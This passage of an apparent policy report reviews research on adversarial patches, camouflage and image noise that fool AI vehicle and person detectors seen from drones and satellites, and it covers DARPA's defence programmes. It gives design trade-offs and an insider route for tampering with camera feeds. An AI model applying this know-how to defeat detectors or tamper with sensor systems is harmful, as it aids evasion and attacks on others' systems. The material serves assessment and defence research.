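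Besides keeping its detail, a patch has to appear at roughly the size its maker planned for. Shrinking a picture by a tenth loses very little detail, but it was enough to disable RAND's pasted patch. Designing a patch to work on average across many sizes helps with the size problem, and using only coarse shapes helps with lost detail, but both leave the design software fewer ways to fool the detector. The remaining option is a bigger pattern, which has to fit on a vehicle's roof. Zhang and colleagues expect that hiding from distant sensors would take patterns at least the size of football fields.

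**Print colours.** Printers cannot reproduce every colour on a screen. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured the loss by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours. The printed colours were on average 46% less saturated than the colours requested. They then computed two sets of patches with otherwise identical settings, one drawing on evenly spaced screen colours and the other only on colours the printer had produced.

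The duller palette did not consistently weaken the patches. The printable patches did clearly better against three of six programs that outline vehicles pixel by pixel. They did worse against two of the four object detectors, though the differences there were small. Colour loss therefore seems manageable if the maker allows for it while computing the pattern. RAND's phone photographs also suggest that ink was not the main problem in the desert.

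**Light and shadow.** The sun was bright on the day of the RAND test, with glare off the Jeep, and the researchers list lighting, along with scale, as a possible reason the patches failed in the phone picture. The Adelaide results are mixed. On the street, the white car lost 80% of its score in shade and 72% in sun, while the grey car lost about 75% in both. In the car park, the one car in shade lost far more than the two in sun, but they were different cars, so the paint may matter as much as the light.

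From 70 degrees off the vertical, a flat roof patch looks about a third as tall as it does from overhead, and the camera also sees the vehicle's unpatterned sides. The person hiding the vehicle does not choose the angle. Movement changes the view from frame to frame, but in Adelaide the roof patches still cut the detector's scores for moving cars by 66% and 71%, slightly less than for parked cars.

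None of these cameras was more than about 120 m from its target, so the tests provide almost no evidence about haze over long distances, although Du and colleagues were mainly interested in satellites. In the desert, dust from the Jeep's wheels sometimes covered the scene. Du and colleagues simulated weather by adding rain, snow, fog and changes of sunlight to their test images, and the effect of the roof patch dropped from 71% to 62% on the street and from 88% to 77% in the car park. Bad weather also makes the detector less accurate. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, simulated weather alone cut the mAP on cars without patches from 0.56 to 0.34.

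### Printed patterns since 2022

Recent papers add less outdoor evidence than they seem to. The table of physical results in Woo and Lee's 2026 paper repeats the Adelaide figures, citing Du and colleagues, and the numbers of video frames match exactly. Shrestha and colleagues refer to Woo and Lee's paper as a separate study of the gap between digital and physical results, but it and Du and colleagues' paper should count as one field test.

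Shrestha and colleagues also printed their own patches, at reduced size, and stuck them on die-cast model vehicles. A model photographed from proportionally closer looks the same size as a real vehicle, so the method is cheap and needs no aircraft. None of the patches worked, so the researchers could say only that the true success rate was probably below 13.3%, a bound that corresponds to about 21 trials at the usual 95% confidence level. Their simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the result is consistent with both a useless patch and one that works as well as predicted.

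In simulation, Shrestha and colleagues found that the computed patches increased the share of vehicles missed by object detectors by at most 2.6 percentage points compared with ordinary printed designs of the same size. On one box truck, a plain grey square on the roof helped a program that outlines vehicles, probably because the bare white box had so few features to recognise.

*The Impact of Real-World Drone Conditions* (2026) is a smaller student project with advisers from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded defence laboratory. It streamed live drone video of patched objects through a detector to study the effects of viewing angle, light, image compression and motion blur, but its abstract gives no results. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, plans tests closer to military conditions in its SABER programme. The newer work has so far neither confirmed nor overturned the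 desert result.

### Finding the patch instead of the vehicle

An adversarial pattern that remains intact in a photograph can still reveal the object it is meant to hide. Adam Van Etten studied this problem entirely digitally at IQT Labs, the research arm of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that the CIA helped to set up in 1999 to bring commercial technology to American intelligence and defence agencies.

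In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) took ten existing patches from the Belgian work on hiding people and the Dutch work on hiding aircraft, pasted them into satellite pictures, and trained a detector to find the patches themselves. The detector had an F1 score of 0.999. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.) A companion post, *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, argues that if such patches are this easy to spot, it hardly matters whether they confuse the aircraft detector, because the defender can run a patch detector beside it.

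Van Etten then tried to make patches that were harder to spot, using VisDrone, a public collection of drone photographs taken from many heights and angles. The detector looked for four classes: buses, cars, trucks and vans. Without patches its mean F1 was 0.55, ranging from 0.43 for trucks to 0.72 for cars. Van Etten computed 24 patches of different sizes, colours and opacity. At an opacity of 1 the patch completely hides the surface beneath it, and at 0.4 it supplies 40% of the colour and the vehicle shows through.

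Opaque patches hid vehicles better, and so did large ones. Across the 24 patches, the correlation between the drop in vehicle detection and opacity was 0.76, and for patch size it was 0.83. Four coloured patches that each covered a quarter of the vehicle's area illustrate the trade-off, though they differed in some other settings:

| Opacity of the patch | F1 for finding the vehicles | F1 for finding the patch |
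|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.55 | – |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.80 |

Averaged over all 24 patches, the F1 score for finding a patch was 0.68, 24% higher than the 0.55 for finding a bare vehicle. Nineteen of the patches were easier to find than the vehicles they were meant to hide. The patch detector had trained on only ten of the 24 but did about as well on most of the others, so a defender would not need a copy of every pattern. Smaller and fainter patches were harder to find but did little to hide the vehicle. One that covered 12% of the vehicle at half opacity lowered the vehicle's F1 score only from 0.55 to 0.49.

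The exceptions were two black-and-white patches, on which the patch detector scored only 0.13 and 0.12. One of them was also the best of all 24 patches at hiding vehicles, cutting the F1 score for vehicle detection to 0.25. Van Etten suspects that the two looked too unlike the mostly coloured patches in the training set. That may be right, but two of the ten training patches were also grey, judging by their names, and the detector easily found several other grey ones. Whatever the cause, a defender may miss a kind of pattern they have never seen, and pattern makers can keep changing their designs.

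Patches pasted into images are probably easier to find than printed ones, because dust, shadow and distance would blur a printed patch's edges as well as weaken its effect. A patch detector in the field would also have to ignore advertising, tarpaulins and painted roofs. Still, patches are a bad trade-off for whoever is hiding, because an enemy who misses the truck may recognise the patch and learn where someone is trying to hide something.

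### Camouflage on simulated vehicles

The Army Research Laboratory has considered how practical adversarial patterns are to make and use from a vehicle crew's point of view. In *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024), a study by Carnegie Mellon University with the laboratory, Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues covered whole vehicles instead of putting a patch on the roof. Their images had a resolution of 12.5 cm per pixel, at which a poster the size of the Adelaide one is about ten pixels long, and they considered such patches too small to be useful.

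An unrestricted pattern over a whole vehicle needs an expensive vinyl printer and trained people to apply it. The researchers therefore tried restrictions that would make the job easier: blocks of about 15 cm, no pattern over parts such as windows, and only five colours, taken from the surrounding ground. A crew could apply such a pattern with coloured stickers. They also tried changing the vehicle's shape. They computed everything in one simulator against three detectors together, then tested it both there and in a more realistic renderer. The scores are the net share of previously detected vehicles that the detectors then missed:

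| Simulated vehicle | Simulator used to compute the pattern | More realistic renderer |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted pattern | 96% | 70% |
| Blocks in five ground colours, windows clear | 13% | 45% |
| Random blocks in five ground colours | 3% | 20% |
| Normal paint, altered shape | 90% | 79% |
| Blocks in five ground colours, slightly altered shape | 89% | 78% |

The practical sticker pattern was much less effective than the unrestricted one, although it still did better than random blocks, which also covered the windows. Its score more than tripled from one simulator to the other, while the unrestricted pattern's fell by a quarter. Results that vary this much between two simulators are weak evidence of how the patterns would perform in a real field. The detectors were also weaker than they could have been because they had trained on synthetic pictures. They reached an average precision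 of only 50 to 63% on real photographs, while versions trained on real photographs exceeded 80%.

Altering the vehicle's shape worked best among the options that needed no bright colours. Older camouflage also breaks up a vehicle's outline. With ordinary paint, however, the change in shape had to be large, and Yeghiazaryan and colleagues judged the result expensive to build and difficult to install and operate. Adding the five-colour blocks halved the deformation needed, but meant changing both the colour and the shape.

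## Camouflage research by European and Chinese defence institutions

RAND's patches failed in the desert, but defence institutes in Europe and China have also designed patterns for uniforms, vehicles and aircraft. These patterns often work well in digitally altered images. Physical tests have used printed clothes, model aircraft and a toy car.

### Belgium's AI-Resistant Camouflage project

A Belgian defence research fund is paying for a project dedicated to camouflage against software, called AI-Resistant Camouflage. The Royal Military Academy lists it as running from 2023 to 2027 with a budget of €0.4 million, which would pay for roughly one researcher over that period.

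To illustrate the problem, the academy ran YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, on a photograph from 1 April 2022, when the Belgian armed forces presented their new camouflage uniform. The software detected the soldiers in the new uniform with about as much confidence as the people in ordinary clothes. The academy calls the uniform's effect on the software "totally negligible".

The Belgian photograph proves little, because soldiers at a presentation are not trying to hide, and camouflage depends on background and distance. A larger test, by a team that includes researchers at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, gave a similar result at short range. In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) dressed simulated people in random camouflage that was not designed to fool any detector, and YOLOv5 missed only 13% of them. In a separate test, the share it missed rose from 17% at 3 m to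 32% at 9 m. Ordinary camouflage may therefore work better against software at the ranges where drones usually operate than it did in the Belgian photograph.

The Belgian project has three phases. The first covers still targets in visible light. The researcher surveys the detectors that armies use or will soon use, looks for weaknesses in their design, and proposes countermeasures, such as printed patterns, for field tests in different light. The second phase adds movement. Some software recognises a person by their gait, or tells a drone from a bird by the way it flies, and a pattern that hides a standing soldier may not work against such software. The third phase extends the work to other sensors, starting with thermal cameras.

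By 2025 the project had listed six papers from its first years. Only one is plainly a test of adversarial patches. Of the others, three are about autonomous weapons or soldiers working alongside AI, one about military cyber security, and one about ways of evaluating camouflage.

### Patches against vision transformers

That test dealt with vision transformers, a newer kind of image software. Most studies of adversarial patterns have attacked convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into a grid of squares and relates every square to every other. This gives it some resistance to random noise in the pixels, and researchers wanted to know whether it also resists adversarial patches.

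In *Vision Transformers* (2025), Cools, Maathuis and colleagues from the Belgian academy, the Netherlands Defence Academy, Germany's Fraunhofer institute and several universities retrained four transformers to sort pictures into "person" and "no person". They used 25,000 pictures cut from the public COCO collection. They then computed adversarial patches against these models, simulating changes in size, angle and light, as well as creases in clothing.

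| Transformer | Accuracy without patch | People missed with patch |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, first trained on a smaller labelled collection | 99.4% | 66% |
| ViT, first trained on a larger labelled collection | 99.4% | 40% |
| DINO, first trained without labels | 95.8% | almost 100% |
| DINOv3, a later version of DINO | 94.2% | 65% |

Cools and colleagues conclude that broader early training makes a transformer harder to fool. The two ViT models are the best evidence for this because they share a design, but the patch for the sturdier model was optimised for a quarter fewer rounds, which may explain part of the gap. The DINOv3 result is harder to interpret because elsewhere in the paper the same classifier is only 81% accurate and misses nearly a third of the people without a patch.

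The patches were also very large, at 30 to 60% of the picture's size, so a plain sheet of card might have hidden many of these people. The study did not compare them with a random patch, a test the researchers list as future work. This omission matters because, in Woo and Lee's pictures of cars, a much smaller random patch had most of the effect of a computed one.

The researchers describe their patches as transferring from convolutional networks to transformers, but by their own account they optimised patches separately for each transformer. So it was the technique that transferred, and an army could use it only if it had the enemy's transformer or a closely related model. One patch computed for one ViT model did work on the other, cutting its confidence that the picture showed a person from 99% to 30%. The study was entirely digital and used classifiers, which are easier to fool than detectors.

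### An attack inside the camera system

TNO, the Dutch institute that tried to hide aircraft with patches in 2020, reported a much larger effect in 2024 by altering images after the camera had taken them, which is not camouflage. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) added a faint layer of computed noise to every frame, changing each pixel by at most about 3% of its range. An untrained person would not notice the noise, but the researchers thought a trained operator might.

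The researchers took their pictures from a public collection of videos of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, armoured carriers, a self-propelled gun and a pickup truck. Each vehicle drove in a circle at distances of 1 km or more from the camera. The researchers trained a YOLOv3 detector on the videos, computed the noise from two of the vehicles (an infantry fighting vehicle and a sport utility vehicle) and tested it on the other seven. They repeated this for each type of video.

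| Video | mAP without noise | mAP with noise | Mean reduction | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, day | 0.62 | 0.02 | 97% | 97% |
| Infrared, night | 0.63 | 0.08 | 87% | 89% |
| Visible light, day | 0.70 | 0.19 | 75% | 78% |

van Lier and colleagues summarise the result as a median reduction of more than 95%. That holds for daytime infrared but not for the other two, going by their own figures for each vehicle. The noise had its weakest effect on the BTR-70, an armoured carrier, which kept an mAP of 0.41 in visible light.

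In a second test, noise computed only from vehicles 1.5 km away lowered mAP from 0.55 to 0.07 at the other distances, from 1 to 4.5 km. Random noise of the same strength lowered the score by less than 1%, and the computed noise with its pixels shuffled lowered it by 16%, so the specific pattern caused most of the drop.

The noise carried over only partly between cameras. Noise from the daytime infrared videos reduced mAP by 39% on night infrared and 29% on visible light. Noise from visible light reduced mAP by only 7% on daytime infrared and 2% on night infrared. The researchers had trained a separate detector for each type of video, so the change of detector may have mattered as much as the change of camera. A detector's owner could compare results from two sensors, because a vehicle missed on one may still be detected on the other.

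These figures do not predict how well paint would work, because a painted pattern shrinks in the image as the camera moves away, while TNO's noise covers the whole frame at full strength at any distance. The attacker also needs the detector itself and access to the camera feed, neither of which a vehicle crew ever has. The researchers suggest that an insider, a captured system or a cyber theft could supply the detector, and that a tampered software update or a visit by a maintenance worker could provide access to the feed. They consider such an attack unlikely but severe. It may also be noticed, because the noise makes losslessly compressed video files larger and a crew may become suspicious when its detector suddenly finds nothing.

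### Splinter patterns at a NATO conference

Fraunhofer's splinter-like camouflage is closer to something a soldier could wear. Its designers presented it in Bath in May 2026 at a military communications conference organised by a NATO science committee. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* describes such patterns as a possible capability for friendly forces, a threat if an enemy adopts them, and a tool for testing one's own detectors.

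The researchers also cut out the simulated people wearing the patterns and pasted them onto other backgrounds, which made the detector better at finding them. On these backgrounds, its average precision was between 0.38 and 0.51 for the computed patterns, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for random patterns in the same colours. The computed patterns therefore still reduced detection when the background changed, which matters because soldiers wear the same uniform in many places.

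However, the people in these pictures were large and near the middle of the frame, unlike a soldier seen from a drone. The researchers want to try patterns that resemble Flecktarn, the German army's spotted camouflage, and leave printing and colour matching to later work.

### Hiding aircraft: a benchmark from Xi'an

In China, the broadest comparison of patches for aircraft comes from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which has long-standing ties to the defence industry. Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, trained ten detectors on DOTA, the collection of overhead images that TNO had used in 2020. For each detector, they computed one patch for the middle of the aircraft and another for the ground beside it.

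The table gives results for six of the ten. Like TNO, the researchers used the detector's own detections in the unaltered images as ground truth, so average precision starts at 1.00.

| Detector | Random noise on the aircraft | Computed patch on the aircraft | Computed patch beside the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| YOLOv5, smallest version | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| YOLOv5, largest version | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
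| Faster R-CNN | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| SSD | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.58 |

In the study, patches reduced average precision by up to 88 points when their maker had access to the detector and up to 85 points when it did not. Both figures come from YOLOv2, the oldest YOLO version tested. Against the Swin Transformer, a patch on the aircraft reduced average precision by only 15 points more than random noise did.

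For seven of the ten detectors, the patch on the ground worked better than the patch on the aircraft. TNO found the opposite in 2020, but it tested only YOLOv2, one of the three detectors here that the patch on the aircraft fooled more easily. The best place for a patch therefore seems to depend on the detector. Ground patches have a small practical advantage for air base crews, who could lay a sheet without touching the aircraft. But if they do not know which detector the enemy uses, they cannot be sure that the ground is the better place.

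Computing a patch on the detector it was meant to fool sometimes made little difference. A patch that Lian and colleagues computed on the largest YOLOv5 left that detector's average precision at 0.74, while one computed on YOLOv2 left it at 0.78. The YOLOv5 patch cut YOLOv2's average precision to 0.09. They conclude that how well a patch transfers depends largely on how robust the detector under attack is. If so, an army that replaces an old detector with a more robust one would gain some protection even from patches made for the new one.

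The researchers also compared coarse patches, 50 pixels wide, with finer ones 150 pixels wide. The two worked about equally well against most detectors, but the coarse patch worked much better against the Swin Transformer. Coarse patches should also lose less of their effectiveness outdoors.

The two physical tests were small. In one, the researchers photographed the patches and pasted the photographs onto aircraft in a public aerial image. The detector's confidence fell for several aircraft, in one case from full confidence to none. This tested the effects of printing and photographing the patches, but not of distance, weather or sunlight on a real airfield. In the other, they placed patches with model aircraft and photographed them from several angles and distances. They report that the patches hid most of the models, but give only example pictures, not a detection rate.

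### Painting the whole vehicle

In *FCA*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, the Chinese armed forces' main research institute, designed a pattern that covers a whole car except the windows, tyres and lights. They argued that a camera moving around a vehicle soon loses sight of patches. They optimised the pattern against the detector YOLOv3 using images from CARLA, a simulator for research on self-driving cars, and then tested it on four other detectors.

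The team said it could not afford to paint a real car, so it printed the pattern on an office laser printer, stuck it to a toy car and took 144 photographs with a phone, from eight directions and three distances in three settings. The table gives the share of photographs in which each detector found the car.

| Detector | Simulated car, plain | Simulated car, patterned | Toy car, plain | Toy car, patterned |
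|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 92% | 32% | 100% | 65% |
| Faster R-CNN | 86% | 34% | 89% | 24% |
| SSD | 82% | 29% | 78% | 29% |
| Mask R-CNN | 89% | 31% | 97% | 29% |

The researchers had developed the pattern against a different detector, so these results show that it transferred well. Coverage seems to explain part of this. An earlier design patterned only the roof, bonnet and doors, and YOLOv5 still detected the toy car in every photograph. Extending that design over the whole body lowered YOLOv5's detection rate to 94% on the toy car, and from 73% to 61% in the simulator.

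Wang and colleagues compared only adversarial designs, so it is unclear how much of the drop came simply from covering a car in strange colours that the detectors had never seen. The result is also weaker because the toy car was photographed at close range and filled much of the picture. In the simulator, the pattern was least reliable at middle distances, where YOLOv5 detected the car in up to 31% of the test images from some directions.

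The Army Research Laboratory's later simulations showed how much less effective such a pattern becomes when a crew has to apply it with stickers in a few dull colours. The Chinese team did not limit its colours in this way. It used only the smoothness penalty, and removing that penalty raised the share of cars that YOLOv5 missed slightly, from 87.7% to 88.6%.

### From cars to clothing

Two members of that team, Tingsong Jiang and Wen Yao, have kept publishing in this field. *AdvTiles* lists papers they co-wrote on a pattern meant to fool people as well as detectors (2023), patches against software that tracks several objects at once (2024), and patches that work in both visible light and infrared (2025). These papers cover a similar range of subjects to the Belgian project's three phases.

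They also co-wrote *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2025), which describes a garment with camouflage that the wearer can switch on. It has a heating layer on the fabric, a printed adversarial pattern above that, and an outer layer that is black when cool and transparent above 30 °C. Heating the garment reveals the pattern and changes how the wearer looks to an infrared camera. People are less likely to notice the pattern because the wearer needs to reveal it only when a drone is nearby. On a hot day, though, the sun could easily heat the black cloth past 30 °C and reveal the pattern.

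In their 2026 paper, *AdvTiles*, Wang and colleagues returned to ordinary printed cloth. They built the pattern from small tiles and had software choose each tile's appearance and position, keeping to camouflage-like shapes and colours. They computed it on simulated people against street scenes in sun, rain, dusk and darkness. In the digital test, YOLOv5 missed 97.5% of the people wearing it, compared with 74% for AdvCaT, an earlier computed camouflage.

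Most of that success probably comes from covering the whole body. When the researchers repeated older, brightly coloured patches across all the clothing, three of those designs also reached 95 to 97%, up from between 39 and 73% as single patches. The tiles add a pattern that looks much more like something a soldier might wear.

Distance reduced the effect sharply. The table shows the share of people YOLOv5 missed in the digital test.

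| Distance from camera | AdvTiles | AdvCaT | Random camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 96% | 65% | 17% |
| 6 m | 93% | 42% | 30% |
| 9 m | 61% | 29% | 32% |

At 9 m, AdvCaT was no better than random camouflage, and the new pattern's lead over random camouflage had shrunk from 79 points to 29. A pattern's effect probably depends on how many pixels the person fills, so a drone with a zoom lens at 100 m might capture the pattern as clearly as this simulated camera did at 5 m. A drone with a wide lens would capture the soldier in a few dozen pixels, too few to show the detector most of the pattern.

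The researchers also had the clothing made and filmed people wearing it indoors and outdoors. The detector missed the wearer more than 90% of the time from most directions, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. This is among the best physical results for clothing, and the test included a proper comparison. The researchers report results by direction but not by distance.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) filmed with a drone for *VFACamou*, and their stated aim is to hide people from drones. Most of the team works at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, a civilian university in Wuhan. They steered their pattern towards standard military colours such as jungle green and desert yellow, and varied the apparent size of the person while computing it. Faster R-CNN missed the person in 93% of digital pictures with this variation in size, compared with 59% without it. The finding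 is useful given RAND's trouble with scale in the desert, although the study covered a narrow range of sizes.

The patterns again transferred unevenly between detectors. The one the team computed against Faster R-CNN made other detectors miss the person in 40% to 96% of pictures. The one computed against YOLOv8 worked in 67% of pictures on YOLOv8 itself but in only 14% on YOLOv9, the next version.

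These percentages also count people whom the detector would have missed anyway. Against SSD, even the weakest rival pattern scored 25%, which suggests SSD misses many people whatever they wear. The Faster R-CNN figures are more trustworthy, because some rival patterns scored only 2 to 4% against that detector.

For the physical test, Yan and colleagues printed the pattern on a long-sleeved T-shirt and trousers, and a drone filmed one person wearing them outdoors in changing poses and at changing distances. They report that the pattern kept working against five detectors. They do not describe filming the same person in ordinary clothes, so readers cannot separate the effect of the pattern from the difficulty of the scene. They computed the pattern for a camera between 2 and 18 degrees above the horizontal, which is the view from a low, distant drone and not from one overhead.

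### Who pays for the research

Readers can look for signs of military backing in a paper's author affiliations, acknowledged grants and stated purpose, but these often give conflicting evidence.

| Work | Where the authors work | Funder they name | Purpose they give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cools and colleagues | Belgian and Dutch military academies, Fraunhofer, universities | None | Border security and law enforcement |
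| van Lier and colleagues | TNO | None | Making military detectors harder to attack |
| *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* | Fraunhofer and a German university | A Fraunhofer research cluster | Military camouflage and testing of detectors |
| Lian and colleagues | Northwestern Polytechnical University | Chinese civilian grants | Hiding aircraft and measuring detectors' weaknesses |
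| Wang and colleagues, 2021 | Chinese Academy of Military Science, Zhejiang University | Chinese civilian grants | Exposing weaknesses in vehicle detectors |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Chinese Academy of Military Science, four universities | None | Testing surveillance systems |
| Yan and colleagues | A civilian university, a vehicle-safety laboratory and a college | None | Hiding soldiers from drones |

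A named grant is the firmest evidence of a military link. The Belgian academy names the defence fund behind its project and lists the transformer study among the project's publications, so the link is certain even though the study itself discusses border control and police work.

Grants alone do not show whether a military institution supported a study. The acknowledgements in the 2021 car study name the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which mainly funds civilian basic research, and a scheme for postgraduates in Hunan province. But most of the study's researchers worked for the Academy of Military Science, and several used e-mail addresses at the National University of Defense Technology, the armed forces' technical university. A military institute that pays researchers' salaries supports their work even if it awards no grant.

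A paper's stated purpose can make the research look more or less military than it is. The 2021 team said it chose cars because vehicle surveillance is common in daily life. Yan and colleagues, who have no evident military employer, wrote that hiding personnel from automatic detection is important "in military scenarios". Researchers may mention a military use to make a paper sound important, so the mention does not show that any army asked for the work. The Xi'an benchmark is a mixed case, since it comes from a university with defence ties and concerns aircraft seen from above, but received civilian grants.

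Roke, a British technology contractor, says it made patches that fooled image classifiers when placed on roads, walls and clothing, and demonstrated them in the customer's own surroundings. It gives no results, and the example it mentions is video surveillance. It does not name the customer, which could be a defence ministry, a police force or a company, so it is unclear whether the work was military.

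### From papers to equipment

None of these papers shows that an army has issued such a pattern to its troops. They all report attacks on publicly available detectors, some of them retrained. An army that had tested a pattern against a captured enemy detector would have good reason to keep the result secret. Published papers may also make the technique look more effective than it is, because researchers seldom publish patterns that fail.

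Publication is weak evidence of an army's intentions. Publishing the exact pattern on its vehicles would be careless, because the enemy could add it to a detector's training pictures. Publishing the method is much less risky, because Bayer and colleagues found that new patterns still work to some extent against a detector retrained on the old ones.

Photographs may not reveal adversarial camouflage to the eye. The brightly coloured patches of 2020 would be easy to recognise on a parked aircraft, but the newer designs from Fraunhofer and the Chinese Academy of Military Science look like ordinary camouflage. An analyst could run a public detector on photographs of a soldier in a suspect uniform, as the Belgian academy did with its own uniform, and compare the results with those for random camouflage in the same colours. If the detector missed the soldier far more often in the suspect uniform,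 that would be a strong clue. If it did not, the uniform might still carry a pattern computed for a detector that the analyst does not have.

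## DARPA programs to make AI resist deception

DARPA has run two programmes to protect detectors from adversarial patterns. GARD, which ran from about 2020 to 2024, funded defences. SABER, announced in 2025, funds teams to attack the American military's own AI systems in field exercises, to find out how easily an enemy could make them fail.

### What GARD paid for

DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), describes an arms race in which each new defence was soon followed by an improved attack. By the time of the call in February 2019, researchers had already published dozens of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them, and the attackers were winning.

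DARPA asked for defences against whole classes of attack and excluded proposals that dealt with only one. It also wanted a theory of why AI systems are vulnerable, and a testbed to measure the defences in realistic scenarios. A team funded for theory or defences could not also build the testbed, so no team evaluated its own work.

The plan ran for 48 months. In the first 12, teams would defend software that used a single camera or microphone. The next 18 months would add several sensors of the same kind and black-box attacks. The final 18 would add mixtures of sensors, such as video with sound, and white-box attacks. DARPA wanted at least one physical test in each phase. Most researchers at the time altered image files, but an enemy is more likely to alter the object in front of the camera.

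The teams could use only previously published attacks. DARPA regarded GARD as basic research, so it also excluded attacks on military systems and work with military data. GARD therefore funded defences, not camouflage, and the teams worked on public photographs, recordings and videos.

GARD's testing rules limit what the program can show about reconnaissance, because an enemy can invent new attacks and public photographs contain few armoured vehicles seen from above. The rules also called for testers to adapt published attacks to each new defence, which could make up for part of this.

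### Two scores for a defence

DARPA judged a defence by comparing four accuracies. N is the system's accuracy when nobody attacks it, and P is its accuracy under attack with no defence. M is its accuracy under the same attack with the new defence, and B is its accuracy under that attack with an existing, baseline defence. The two scores are the Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) and the Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD):

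DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

DFOM is the share of the lost accuracy that the defence restores, so a score of 1 means it restores all of it and 0 means it restores none. DIBD compares the new defence's gain with the baseline's.

Suppose a detector finds 80% of the trucks in ordinary pictures and 20% when the trucks carry a pattern. A baseline defence raises that to 35% and a new one to 50%. The new defence has restored 30 of the 60 lost points, so its DFOM is 0.5. The baseline restored 15 points, so the DIBD is 2. DARPA's goals rose with each phase:

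| Phase | DFOM goal for all types of data | DIBD goal for images | DIBD goal for sound and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Second | 0.7 | 2 | 10 |
| Third | 0.95 | 3 | 100 |

The final goal for images was a DFOM of 0.95, which in the truck example would mean finding 77% of the trucks despite the pattern, almost as many as without it.

DIBD is the new defence's DFOM divided by the baseline's. A defence normally cannot restore more than 100% of the loss, so a DIBD of 100 is possible only if the baseline restores 1% or less. The final goals for sound and video were therefore achievable only if existing defences restored almost none of the loss.

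Neither score accounts for a defence's drawbacks when there is no attack. Most reconnaissance pictures contain no adversarial pattern, so a defence that makes the detector slightly worse on all of them could do more harm than the attack. DARPA intended to consider computing time and energy use alongside the scores, though.

### A weak defence on satellite pictures

GARD's testbed, Armory, is free for anyone to download. According to DARPA's *GARD* web page, researchers from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google created the programme's public tools. Armory's *Scenarios* includes a satellite test that is close to military reconnaissance. Its detector is a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO and then on xView, the public collection of satellite images that RAND also used.

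The defence in this test is JPEG compression, the ordinary method of shrinking photograph files. It discards fine detail and, it is hoped, the computed pattern too. Armory's developers tried two published methods of computing a patch, at three sizes, on 100 pictures. Accuracy is measured as mAP, and N is 0.284 throughout.

| Attack | Patch width in pixels | mAP without defence (P) | mAP with JPEG (M) | DFOM |
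|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked PGD | 50 | 0.142 | 0.139 | −0.02 |
| Masked PGD | 75 | 0.071 | 0.094 | 0.11 |
| Masked PGD | 100 | 0.076 | 0.092 | 0.08 |
| Robust DPatch | 50 | 0.193 | 0.184 | −0.10 |
| Robust DPatch | 75 | 0.184 | 0.146 | −0.38 |
| Robust DPatch | 100 | 0.173 | 0.165 | −0.07 |

For the 75-pixel patch in the second row, JPEG restored 0.023 of the 0.213 that the attack had removed, which gives a DFOM of 0.11. Against the other attack at the same size, the detector scored 0.038 lower with JPEG than without it. The attack alone had lowered the score by 0.100, so the DFOM is −0.38. JPEG made detection worse in four of the six tests. It also cut the detector's mAP from 0.284 to 0.232 on pictures with no patch, probably because many objects in satellite pictures are only a few pixels wide and lose detail when compressed.

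Another Armory test suggests why JPEG compression fails here. A classifier that sorts overhead scenes into types, such as airport or forest, was 93% accurate without an attack. Faint adversarial noise across the whole picture cut that to 6%, and JPEG brought it back to 40%. A patch covering up to a quarter of the picture cut accuracy to 23%, or 21% with JPEG. Compression can remove faint noise, but a patch's strong colours and large shapes survive it. The testers computed both attacks against the undefended classifier, so an attacker who knew about the compression might have reduced accuracy further.

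JPEG is a simple reference point and does not represent GARD's best work, but using it as the baseline shows that DIBD can mislead. Against the 75-pixel patch in the second row, a new defence would reach the final DIBD goal of 3 with an mAP of only 0.14, which restores just a third of the mAP lost to the attack. Reaching the DFOM goal of 0.95 would take an mAP of 0.27. Against the attack in the fifth row, JPEG lowers mAP, so a good new defence would get a negative DIBD.

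### A flood of false boxes

Some attacks harm a detector mainly by causing false detections. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* includes a test on 20 simulated overhead images from the CARLA driving simulator. The testers inserted a computed patch into each scene and ran two detectors, one using an ordinary camera and the other using a camera and a distance sensor.

| Measure | Camera, no patch | Camera, patch | Camera and distance, no patch | Camera and distance, patch |
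|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Share of real objects missed | 29% | 80% | 29% | 56% |
| False detections per image | 3.1 | 56.1 | 2.9 | 29.5 |

An analyst who spends two seconds on each box would need under two hours to dismiss the false ones in 1,000 ordinary pictures, but 31 hours if every picture contained a patch. The analyst could raise the confidence threshold to remove false boxes, but that would also discard some of the remaining real objects. The analyst could instead switch the detector off for that area and look at the pictures directly, as analysts did before Maven.

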